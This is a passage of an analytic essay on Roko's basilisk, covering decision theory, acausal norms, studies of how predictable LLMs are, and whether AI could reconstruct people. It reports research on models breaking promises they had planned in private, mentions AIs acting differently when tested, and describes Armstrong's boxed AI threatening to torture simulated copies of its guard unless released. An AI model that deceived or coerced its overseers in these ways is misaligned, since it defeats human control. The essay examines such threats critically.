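If abstract reasoning is the right method, one answer is that a powerful optimiser that wanted to have existed sooner would punish, because a policy of punishing would have brought it more help.

Another answer is that the AI would bluff. According to one LessWrong user, a person who has only thought philosophically about the AI, without working through the mathematics of how it works, can't tell a real threat from a bluff, and the AI would know this. The user recalls that someone once asked Soares whether a superintelligence could push the remaining doubt below one in 10^24, and that Soares said yes, without qualification. Nobody could measure such a number, but the objection depends on an answer of this kind when the stakes are astronomical, because an AI might then act on a link far too weak for any human to notice.

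The AI might also follow causal decision theory, which would give it no reason to punish people who are already dead. Being a powerful optimiser doesn't settle which decision theory it follows. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that agents with an acausal decision theory may get the highest expected utility as that theory calculates it, but it doesn't follow that selection favours them. People often conflate these two claims. The essay adds that AIs can cooperate by conditioning their actions on each other's source code without any acausal theory, so AIs that cooperate aren't necessarily potential basilisks.

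Finally, the AI might refrain from punishment because it accepts a norm against coercion. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues that agents who can't contact each other would do better to look for norms nearly all of them could accept than to bargain with one partner at a time. He thinks stories about nested simulations are misleading, because arguments and proofs take much less computation than simulations. The two FairBots that cooperate by proof are one example. Critch also mentions Payor's lemma, an even simpler result that shows how short the reasoning can be.

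Let *x* be the statement that everyone keeps some norm, and let □*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". Suppose we can prove that everyone keeps the norm if there is a proof that □*x* implies *x*, or in symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* implies *x*" is also true, since an implication with a true conclusion is true.
2. So if there is a proof of *x*, there is also a proof of "□*x* implies *x*".
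3. By the assumption, *x* is then true. We have therefore proved that □*x* implies *x*.
4. This gives us a proof of "□*x* implies *x*", which is what the assumption requires.
5. So *x* is true, and everyone keeps the norm.

No party in this argument simulates another, but the assumption is about how every party behaves, and a human can't check it for a superintelligence that doesn't exist. If the AI ignores such proofs, the assumption is false and the five steps don't establish their conclusion. The lemma also works for any statement *x*, so if the AI and its targets acted on proofs in the right way, *x* could equally be "the AI punishes refusal and people give in".

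Critch therefore needs a separate reason to expect kind norms. He suggests that respect for boundaries, which means not crossing one without the consent of whoever is on the other side, is likely to be widespread. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Every separate being has some boundary, so the norm is easy to think of and agree on. Torturing people to extract their help would be an extreme violation of it.

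Wei Dai doubted this in the comments on the post, asking why civilisations wouldn't instead merge all their goals into one and pursue that. He also thinks humanity is in great danger of losing control of AI, and sees no reason to think our civilisation is unusual. Most members of Critch's acausal society might therefore be AIs that other civilisations created by accident, and it is even harder to guess what those would agree on. Critch answered that merging goals raises questions about boundaries too. For example, the parties would have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and how to deal with someone who had exaggerated their preferences to get a larger share.

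A norm could also exist without covering humans. The LessWrong user who thinks the basilisk may work suggests that superintelligences might protect only minds that can take part in their reasoning, much as people who respect each other's rights kill microbes with soap. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms. He offers the norms as a reason to worry less about acausal trade, but doesn't claim they make AI safe.

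So the same starting point leads to punishment if the AI is updateless and people can predict what it would do, and to no punishment if people can't predict this, if the AI reasons causally, or if it accepts the norm. To know which case applies, a human has to learn something about the particular AI, which abstract reasoning was supposed to make unnecessary.

People who think hard about the question might be right 51% of the time or only 49%, and there is no record of past predictions to show which. The difference matters to the defender's argument that a little accuracy is enough, because at 49% tracking is negative and punishing reduces the help the AI gets.

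### How predictable present models are

edgecase64 argues that a weak signal can be enough for a trade if the reward is large. Imagine a historian who discovers that an ancient civilisation cared about apples in particular places, and cared about its legacy. As far as she knows nothing destroyed it, so it may have descendants who would give $50 to a charity she likes if she put an apple in the right spot. She might reasonably put one there. But the civilisation left records, and the historian would have read different ones if it had cared about pears. A future AI can't leave records for people who live before it. The closest thing they have is evidence about the systems that may lead to it.

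Researchers have a measure for how well people can use such evidence. Simulatability is how accurately people can predict a model's outputs from explanations of its behaviour. Testing this on people is slow, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) estimates it with a second model that stands in for the human reader. One version of the stand-in gets the explanations during training and another doesn't, and the score is

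simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

If the stand-in predicts 70% of the outputs correctly without explanations and 78% with them, the score is 8 points. Like tracking, this is a difference between two probabilities, so a forecaster who is right 95% of the time only because the model nearly always gives the same answer gets no credit. The explanations have to come from the model being predicted, and there are none for an AI that nobody has built.

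Predicting an AI's strategic choices is closer to the basilisk problem than predicting its ordinary outputs. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game-like scenarios. The researchers' statistical method used a model's choices in only five to ten scenarios to forecast its choices in others. The forecasts explained 51% of the variation on average (*R*² = 0.51) and 70% in the most predictable case. That is far better than nothing from so few observations, but it leaves about half the variation unexplained, even though the researchers could question the models as often as they liked.

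General descriptions of the models were much less useful. Some families of models reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction about being rational, so a forecaster who knew only that a system was trying to be rational could have got the direction of the effect wrong. One regularity that does fit Hofstadter's argument is that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves, so their cooperation depended on correlation rather than identity.

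In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length first. Earlier studies had reported that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. These findings don't refute Hofstadter's argument for superrationality, which requires players to know that they all think alike. But anyone who had predicted from his argument alone that better reasoners would cooperate more would have been wrong.

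An AI's good behaviour in one situation is also poor evidence of how it will behave in another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play six repeated games in groups. In each round, a model made a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break its word almost every time in another. Most broken promises were deliberate, and in the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of them were already in the private plan. An observer would have needed to read the plans to foresee these, because the announcements alone were badly misleading. People who worry about the basilisk can see neither its plans nor its announcements, and have to rely on other people's guesses about both.

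These results come from many small decisions by existing systems, and the forecasts in the largest study came from a formula fitted to each model's own choices. They can't show how a superintelligence would treat people who failed to help it. It might be more consistent than present models, and so easier to predict, or it might behave differently whenever it noticed that someone was testing it. But the results are evidence against trying to predict an AI's behavior from its capability alone, without observing it, since that approach does badly even for models that are easy to check.

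The AI should become easier to predict as it gets closer to being built. Developers who work on its immediate predecessors could run tests, read its plans and perhaps find out whether it would punish anyone. They might be the first people whose expectations depend on its actual policy. But they are also the people best placed to change that policy, and they would have a strong reason to do so if they discovered that it planned to torture people. Soares makes the same point about bargains, arguing that anyone who can verify that an AI will keep a complicated deal can probably build one that doesn't need the deal. An engineer with no say over the design would be worse off, because she might recognise the threat without being able to remove it, though she could still tell her colleagues.

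## Can an AI predict or reconstruct a particular human?

The AI has an easier job than the humans who try to predict it, because by the time it exists, they have already acted and many have left records. Writers on the basilisk often say that the AI "simulates" its victims, but the word can mean forecasting what a person will choose, finding out afterwards what she did, or rebuilding her as a conscious mind in a computer.

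### What each version requires

In the basic version, the AI punishes living people who knew about it and didn't help. It only needs records to identify them. Bank statements show who gave money, and emails and forum posts show who had heard the argument. Someone who read about it once and never mentioned it would be harder to find, but the threat can still work if the AI makes some mistakes. A person deciding whether to help cares how much helping lowers her chance of punishment. If the AI punishes 90% of those who refused and, by mistake, 10% of those who helped, helping lowers her risk by 80 percentage points. If it can't tell the two groups apart and punishes half of each, helping makes no difference.

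Other versions require more.

| What the AI wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Punish living people who knew and didn't help | Records of what they knew and did |
| Decide whether a policy of punishing is worthwhile | A forecast of how people respond on average |
| Spare people whom no threat would have moved | An estimate of what each person would have done under another policy |
| Punish people who have died | A reconstruction whose fate the original would have cared about |
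| Make you doubt that you are the original | Copies that can't tell they are copies |

No record shows what someone would have done if the AI had had a different policy. An AI that wants to spare people who would not have helped under any policy therefore has to make a kind of forecast about them, even after they are dead.

### Forecasting from earlier choices

Researchers have tested how well present language models predict individual people, though nobody can test a superintelligence's forecasts. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. *Nature* published the journal version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, in 2025.

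Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of the training data and scored Centaur on the probability it gave to each of their choices. The scores are negative logarithms, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58 (about 56%), and specialised psychological models averaged 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. In logical reasoning, which the training data didn't cover, it still did better than Llama, but it typically gave the actual answer only about a 19% chance.

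Centaur was not trained on data from these participants, but it was given each one's earlier choices in the same experiment before it predicted the next. This is like predicting someone's tenth bet at a slot machine from the first nine. A person deciding whether to give in to a future AI has no such record of similar decisions.

Xie and Zhu suggested in 2025 that Centaur might be using these earlier choices as a shortcut. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) distinguishes several versions of this charge. The strongest is that a person's past choices already contain everything useful for predicting the next one, so a model could ignore the instructions, options and results and be just as accurate. A weaker version is that the model uses the layout of the text to find the choices but doesn't use its meaning.

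A reconstruction would have to produce a person's behaviour without a record to continue, and Centaur is less convincing at this. Binz and colleagues reported that it explored in a human-like way when it played a gambling task by itself. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur's behaviour in such a task differed substantially from people's, and didn't change with the number of rounds left as theirs does. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the right one.

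Critics also dispute what successful prediction would show. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues treat Centaur's match with human behaviour as a sign that it shares something with the mechanisms of human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition that could fit almost any data with some statistical regularity. This objection matters under functional decision theory, which counts only forecasts that follow a person's reasoning, but not under evidential decision theory.

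### Digital twins

Centaur is given what a person did a minute ago but almost no information about who she is. A digital twin is a language model given a long description of one person and told to answer as she would. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), researchers asked more than 2,000 Americans over 500 questions on topics such as personality, finances and reasoning. Twins built from the answers predicted the same people's other answers 87% as accurately as the people themselves did when they took the questions again.

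Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, registered their measures in advance, and asked the twins the same questions. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people.

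| What the simulation used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Two and a half hours of questions made the twins no more accurate, within the margin of error, than a list of facts such as age, income and party did. The twins got better at telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 explains only about 4% of the variation. Their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were imitating.

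The twins were also too rational. They had knowledge that their humans lacked, and they didn't show some common biases unless the experiment was a famous one that was probably in the model's training data. A predictor with this fault might greatly overestimate how many people would act on an elaborate argument about a future AI. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none improved on their best results from GPT-4.1. Using Centaur made the twins worse.

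An earlier study had raised hopes for using interviews to simulate people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then simulated them from the transcripts. The simulations matched the participants' answers on a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

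A revised version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and includes more comparisons. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys matched 72.8% of people's answers to the social survey. Guessing the most common answer for everyone matched 59.3%, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The simulations therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between those two figures, a much better result than Peng and colleagues found.

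The participants also played five economic games for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma. These games are closer to what the basilisk demands, since the players have to decide how much to give up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information missed people's choices by an average of 0.29. Predicting the group's average for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Knowing someone's life story therefore gave no better predictions than using the group's average. Park and colleagues pool the five games, so the result for the prisoner's dilemma could have been different. Three of the researchers founded a company that develops such simulations, but that is unlikely to explain a result unfavourable to them.

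This may be because people describe themselves in interviews without revealing how they decide when something is at stake. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), which tested predictions of people's answers to 25 dilemmas, makes the same distinction in its subtitle, "Interviews Elicit Traits, Not Decision Policies".

### Averages and single choices

The AI needs only an average to decide whether punishment is worthwhile, and present models are better at forecasting groups than individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated players with people in a large prisoner's dilemma experiment on a network. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both groups. But the simulated players were more alike than the people and responded differently to their neighbours'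 choices, and the overall cooperation rate did not show these differences.

Even for groups, predicting the direction of an effect is easier than predicting its size. When Park and colleagues simulated five published experiments, the simulations ranked the effects well (*r* = 0.92) but typically made them about five times too large. An AI that overestimated the effect of threats this much would expect far more help than it got, and might adopt a punishment policy that wasn't worthwhile.

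A particular person is hard to predict partly because she may not be consistent herself. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that noise in human answers limits how well any digital twin can match them. That limit can be higher than the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If someone gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions 88.4% of the time, independently on each occasion, two sets of her answers will agree 79.5% of the time (0.884² + 0.116²), but a forecaster who knows her usual answers will be right 88.4% of the time. A forecaster who also knew what had happened to her that morning might do better still. Knowing her usual answers helps less with hard choices, because someone who is evenly torn doesn't have one.

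The standard reply is that Newcomb's problem doesn't require an expert predictor, since any accuracy above 50.05% is enough with the usual sums. Present twins would easily pass this threshold. If half of people choose each option and the twins predict each option half the time, a correlation of *r* makes the twins right with probability (1 + *r*)/2, whichever option the person chooses. A correlation of 0.197 gives an accuracy of about 60%. Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma needs 71%, which would require a correlation of about 0.43.

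The reply is correct about the numbers, but a person's decision also has to give her evidence about the forecast. If a twin's forecast relies mainly on her age, income and party, she may be in the same position as the student who knew what Cassandra expected of philosophy students. A forecaster can also be accurate without telling people apart. When Park and colleagues trained one model on other participants' choices in the games, its average error fell to 0.24, but it did this by giving nearly everybody the same prediction, so nobody could have changed the forecast by being a different kind of person.

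### Rebuilding someone who has died

To punish the dead, the AI would need to simulate them accurately, and surviving records such as bank statements would not be enough. According to the RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk*, an accurate simulation would require an enormous amount of data that no longer exists, and recovering it would mean reversing entropy. As far as physicists know, the information isn't strictly destroyed, but it has spread into the motions of countless molecules. Some of it has also left Earth as light, which no AI can catch up with. Light that escaped in July 2010 is now more than sixteen light years away.

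Most people leave behind writing, photographs, perhaps some DNA, and other people's memories of them. An AI could build a plausible person from these, but many different people would fit the same evidence. If the records left open just 100 independent yes-or-no facts about someone's mind, there would be 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. The AI could choose a likely one, and the original person's friends might not notice any difference. Whether a donor in 2010 should worry about what happens to the reconstructed person is a separate question. According to the RationalWiki article, some LessWrong users nevertheless took reconstruction seriously enough to look for ways to erase the evidence about themselves.

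Small errors can also grow. In a chaotic system, an error of one part in a billion that doubles at each step is as large as the system after thirty steps. Brains may be chaotic in some respects, but people's characters are fairly stable, and most of their choices don't depend on one neuron. A reconstruction of a generous person would probably still be generous if the AI got a few details wrong. Small errors matter most when the person was nearly undecided, so a reconstruction could capture someone's personality and still choose differently in the decision the AI would punish her for.

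The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine" (2013) that even a living person might be impossible to copy well enough.

1. To predict someone almost perfectly, a machine would need a copy of everything in her brain that affects her choices.
2. By the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state.
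3. Tiny quantum events might affect whether a neuron fires, and the brain might amplify this until it changes a decision.
4. If so, some of what the machine needs is in a form that it can't copy, and measuring it would disturb it.

Aaronson speculates that some of the unpredictability in people's choices comes from "freebits", quantum states that have survived from the early universe and for which nobody can calculate even the probabilities. Randomness alone wouldn't make people unpredictable in the sense he wants. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can state the exact probability, and a machine might do the same for a person's choices.

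Aaronson offers this as a possibility that science could refute. It would fail if a scanner could read everything that matters in the brain, such as the pattern of connections and firing, and quantum details added only ordinary noise. Many neuroscientists would expect this, though nobody has shown it by copying a brain. Even if Aaronson is right, his argument rules out only near-perfect prediction. A predictor that is right 60% of the time doesn't need the brain's quantum states, and neither does an AI working from old emails. The argument is strongest against scenarios in which the AI has to produce an exact copy.

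### You might be the copy

Punishing a copy is no threat to someone who doesn't care about copies of herself. Stuart Armstrong's "The AI in a box boxes you", posted on LessWrong in February 2010, gets around this by making the victim unsure whether she is the original or a copy. An AI locked in a box tells its guard, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will all start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and that it will torture them only if they refuse to let it out. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he's outside the box.

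If Dave thinks he is equally likely to be the original or any one of a million copies, the chance that he is the original is 1 in 1,000,001. Even a causal decision theorist has a reason to give in, because if he is a copy, refusing will cause his own torture. The RationalWiki article points out that Roko's post doesn't use this argument, though people often combine the two.

The copies must be unable to tell that they are copies. An AI that has only exchanged text with Dave would have to invent most of his childhood, but the copy would have nothing to compare the invented memories with. So the AI can use a much less accurate reconstruction than it would need to punish a dead donor. However, inaccurate copies remember different things and see different rooms than Dave does, and the more they differ from him, the less reason he has to think he might be one of them.

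Dave also needs a rule for counting observers. In "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that someone who learns he has a duplicate in a subjectively identical state should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate. But Dave has only heard the AI claim that he has duplicates, and Elga's rule doesn't settle what he should think if the AI may be lying.

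Suppose he gives its story a 1% chance before considering who he is. On one view, he should keep that 1%, because he would be having this conversation whether or not the AI was lying, and only then divide it among himself and the copies. His chance of being a copy is then just under 1%. On another view, known as the self-indication assumption, he should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in his situation they contain. The story gets a million times more weight, and his chance of being a copy is

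(0.01 × 1,000,000) / (0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1) ≈ 99.99%.

The AI could then frighten Dave more by claiming to run more copies of him. If it claimed a billion, he would be almost certain to be one of them, even if he gave the story only one chance in a million. A lying AI could exploit the self-indication assumption in this way, which is some reason to distrust the assumption here, though philosophers haven't agreed on a better rule.

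The AI in the box has an obvious motive, since Dave can still let it out. But the basilisk would gain from its copies only if the real donors had already suspected that they might be copies, and suspected it because the AI was going to make some. Simulation therefore removes the need for donors to care about a copy, but their suspicion must still track what the AI will do.

### The Bayesian version

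*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong post, tries to make the argument without blackmail. The question is whether you should do everything you can to create an observer who faces this same question and will suffer horribly for answering no. If others have answered yes, you could be one of the observers they created.

The post compares two hypotheses. In the first, the world is as it appears. It has about 7 billion people, of whom perhaps one in ten thousand ever asks the question. In the second, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers who are all asking it. You notice that you are asking it. If you reason as though you were picked at random from all observers, which Nick Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, the probability that you would be asking the question is 0.0001 under the first hypothesis and about 1 under the second. Your observation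 therefore favours the second by a factor of about 10,000.

Multiplying that factor by the odds you gave the second hypothesis beforehand gives your new odds, but the post never estimates those earlier odds. If you started at one in a thousand, you end up about 91% sure that you are in such a universe, but if you started at one in a million, you end up only about 1% sure.

The factor also depends entirely on the counting rule.

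| How you count | Factor in favour of the simulated universe |
|---|---|
| You are a random member of all observers | 10,000 |
| You are a random member of those who ask the question | 1 |
| Exactly one observer is you on either hypothesis | 1 |
| More observers like you make a hypothesis more likely (with 7 trillion simulated) | 10,000,000 |

In the second row, everyone in the group asks the question under both hypotheses, so asking it isn't evidence for either. The post's author raises the third possibility in the comments, after reading another of Armstrong's posts, and admits that it would make the argument fail. The last row uses the self-indication assumption. The ordinary world contains about 700,000 people who ask the question, and 7 trillion is ten million times as many. Without a reason to prefer one of these rules, the calculation can't show that anyone should worry.

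Even with the most favourable rule, the evidence doesn't single out punishment. Your observation would be just as likely in a universe full of simulated people whom somebody rewards for answering no. The author concedes that the reasoning works for any hypothesis on which most observers have your thoughts, and that it may lead to solipsism, but thinks the basilisk at least explains why so many observers would have them. But a universe in which someone was studying how people respond to the basilisk would explain that too.

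One commenter thinks the argument fails because human psychology can't process acausal blackmail, and claims that nobody has changed what they invest in AI because of it. The same commenter had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for bringing it closer, which is the same idea in a form people seem to accept more easily. Rolf Nelson originally proposed a way to turn the threat around. Humans would commit to creating thousands of AIs that simulate the whole situation and punish any AI that tortures simulated people. A real AI would then have to account for the chance that it was in one of these simulations. The post's author thought this might work as a deterrent, but disliked it because it means creating intelligent beings to punish some of them.

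When others argued that a rational AI has no reason to carry out its threat, the author replied that the AI might be unsure whether it was itself a simulation, and might punish people because it feared punishment for not doing so. This would give it a selfish, causal motive, which Roko's AI lacked. But the AI would have to think that whoever was simulating it wanted cruelty, and Nelson's proposal gives it a reason to expect the opposite. Like the humans it was threatening, the AI would be trying to guess the wishes of a more powerful mind it could not observe.
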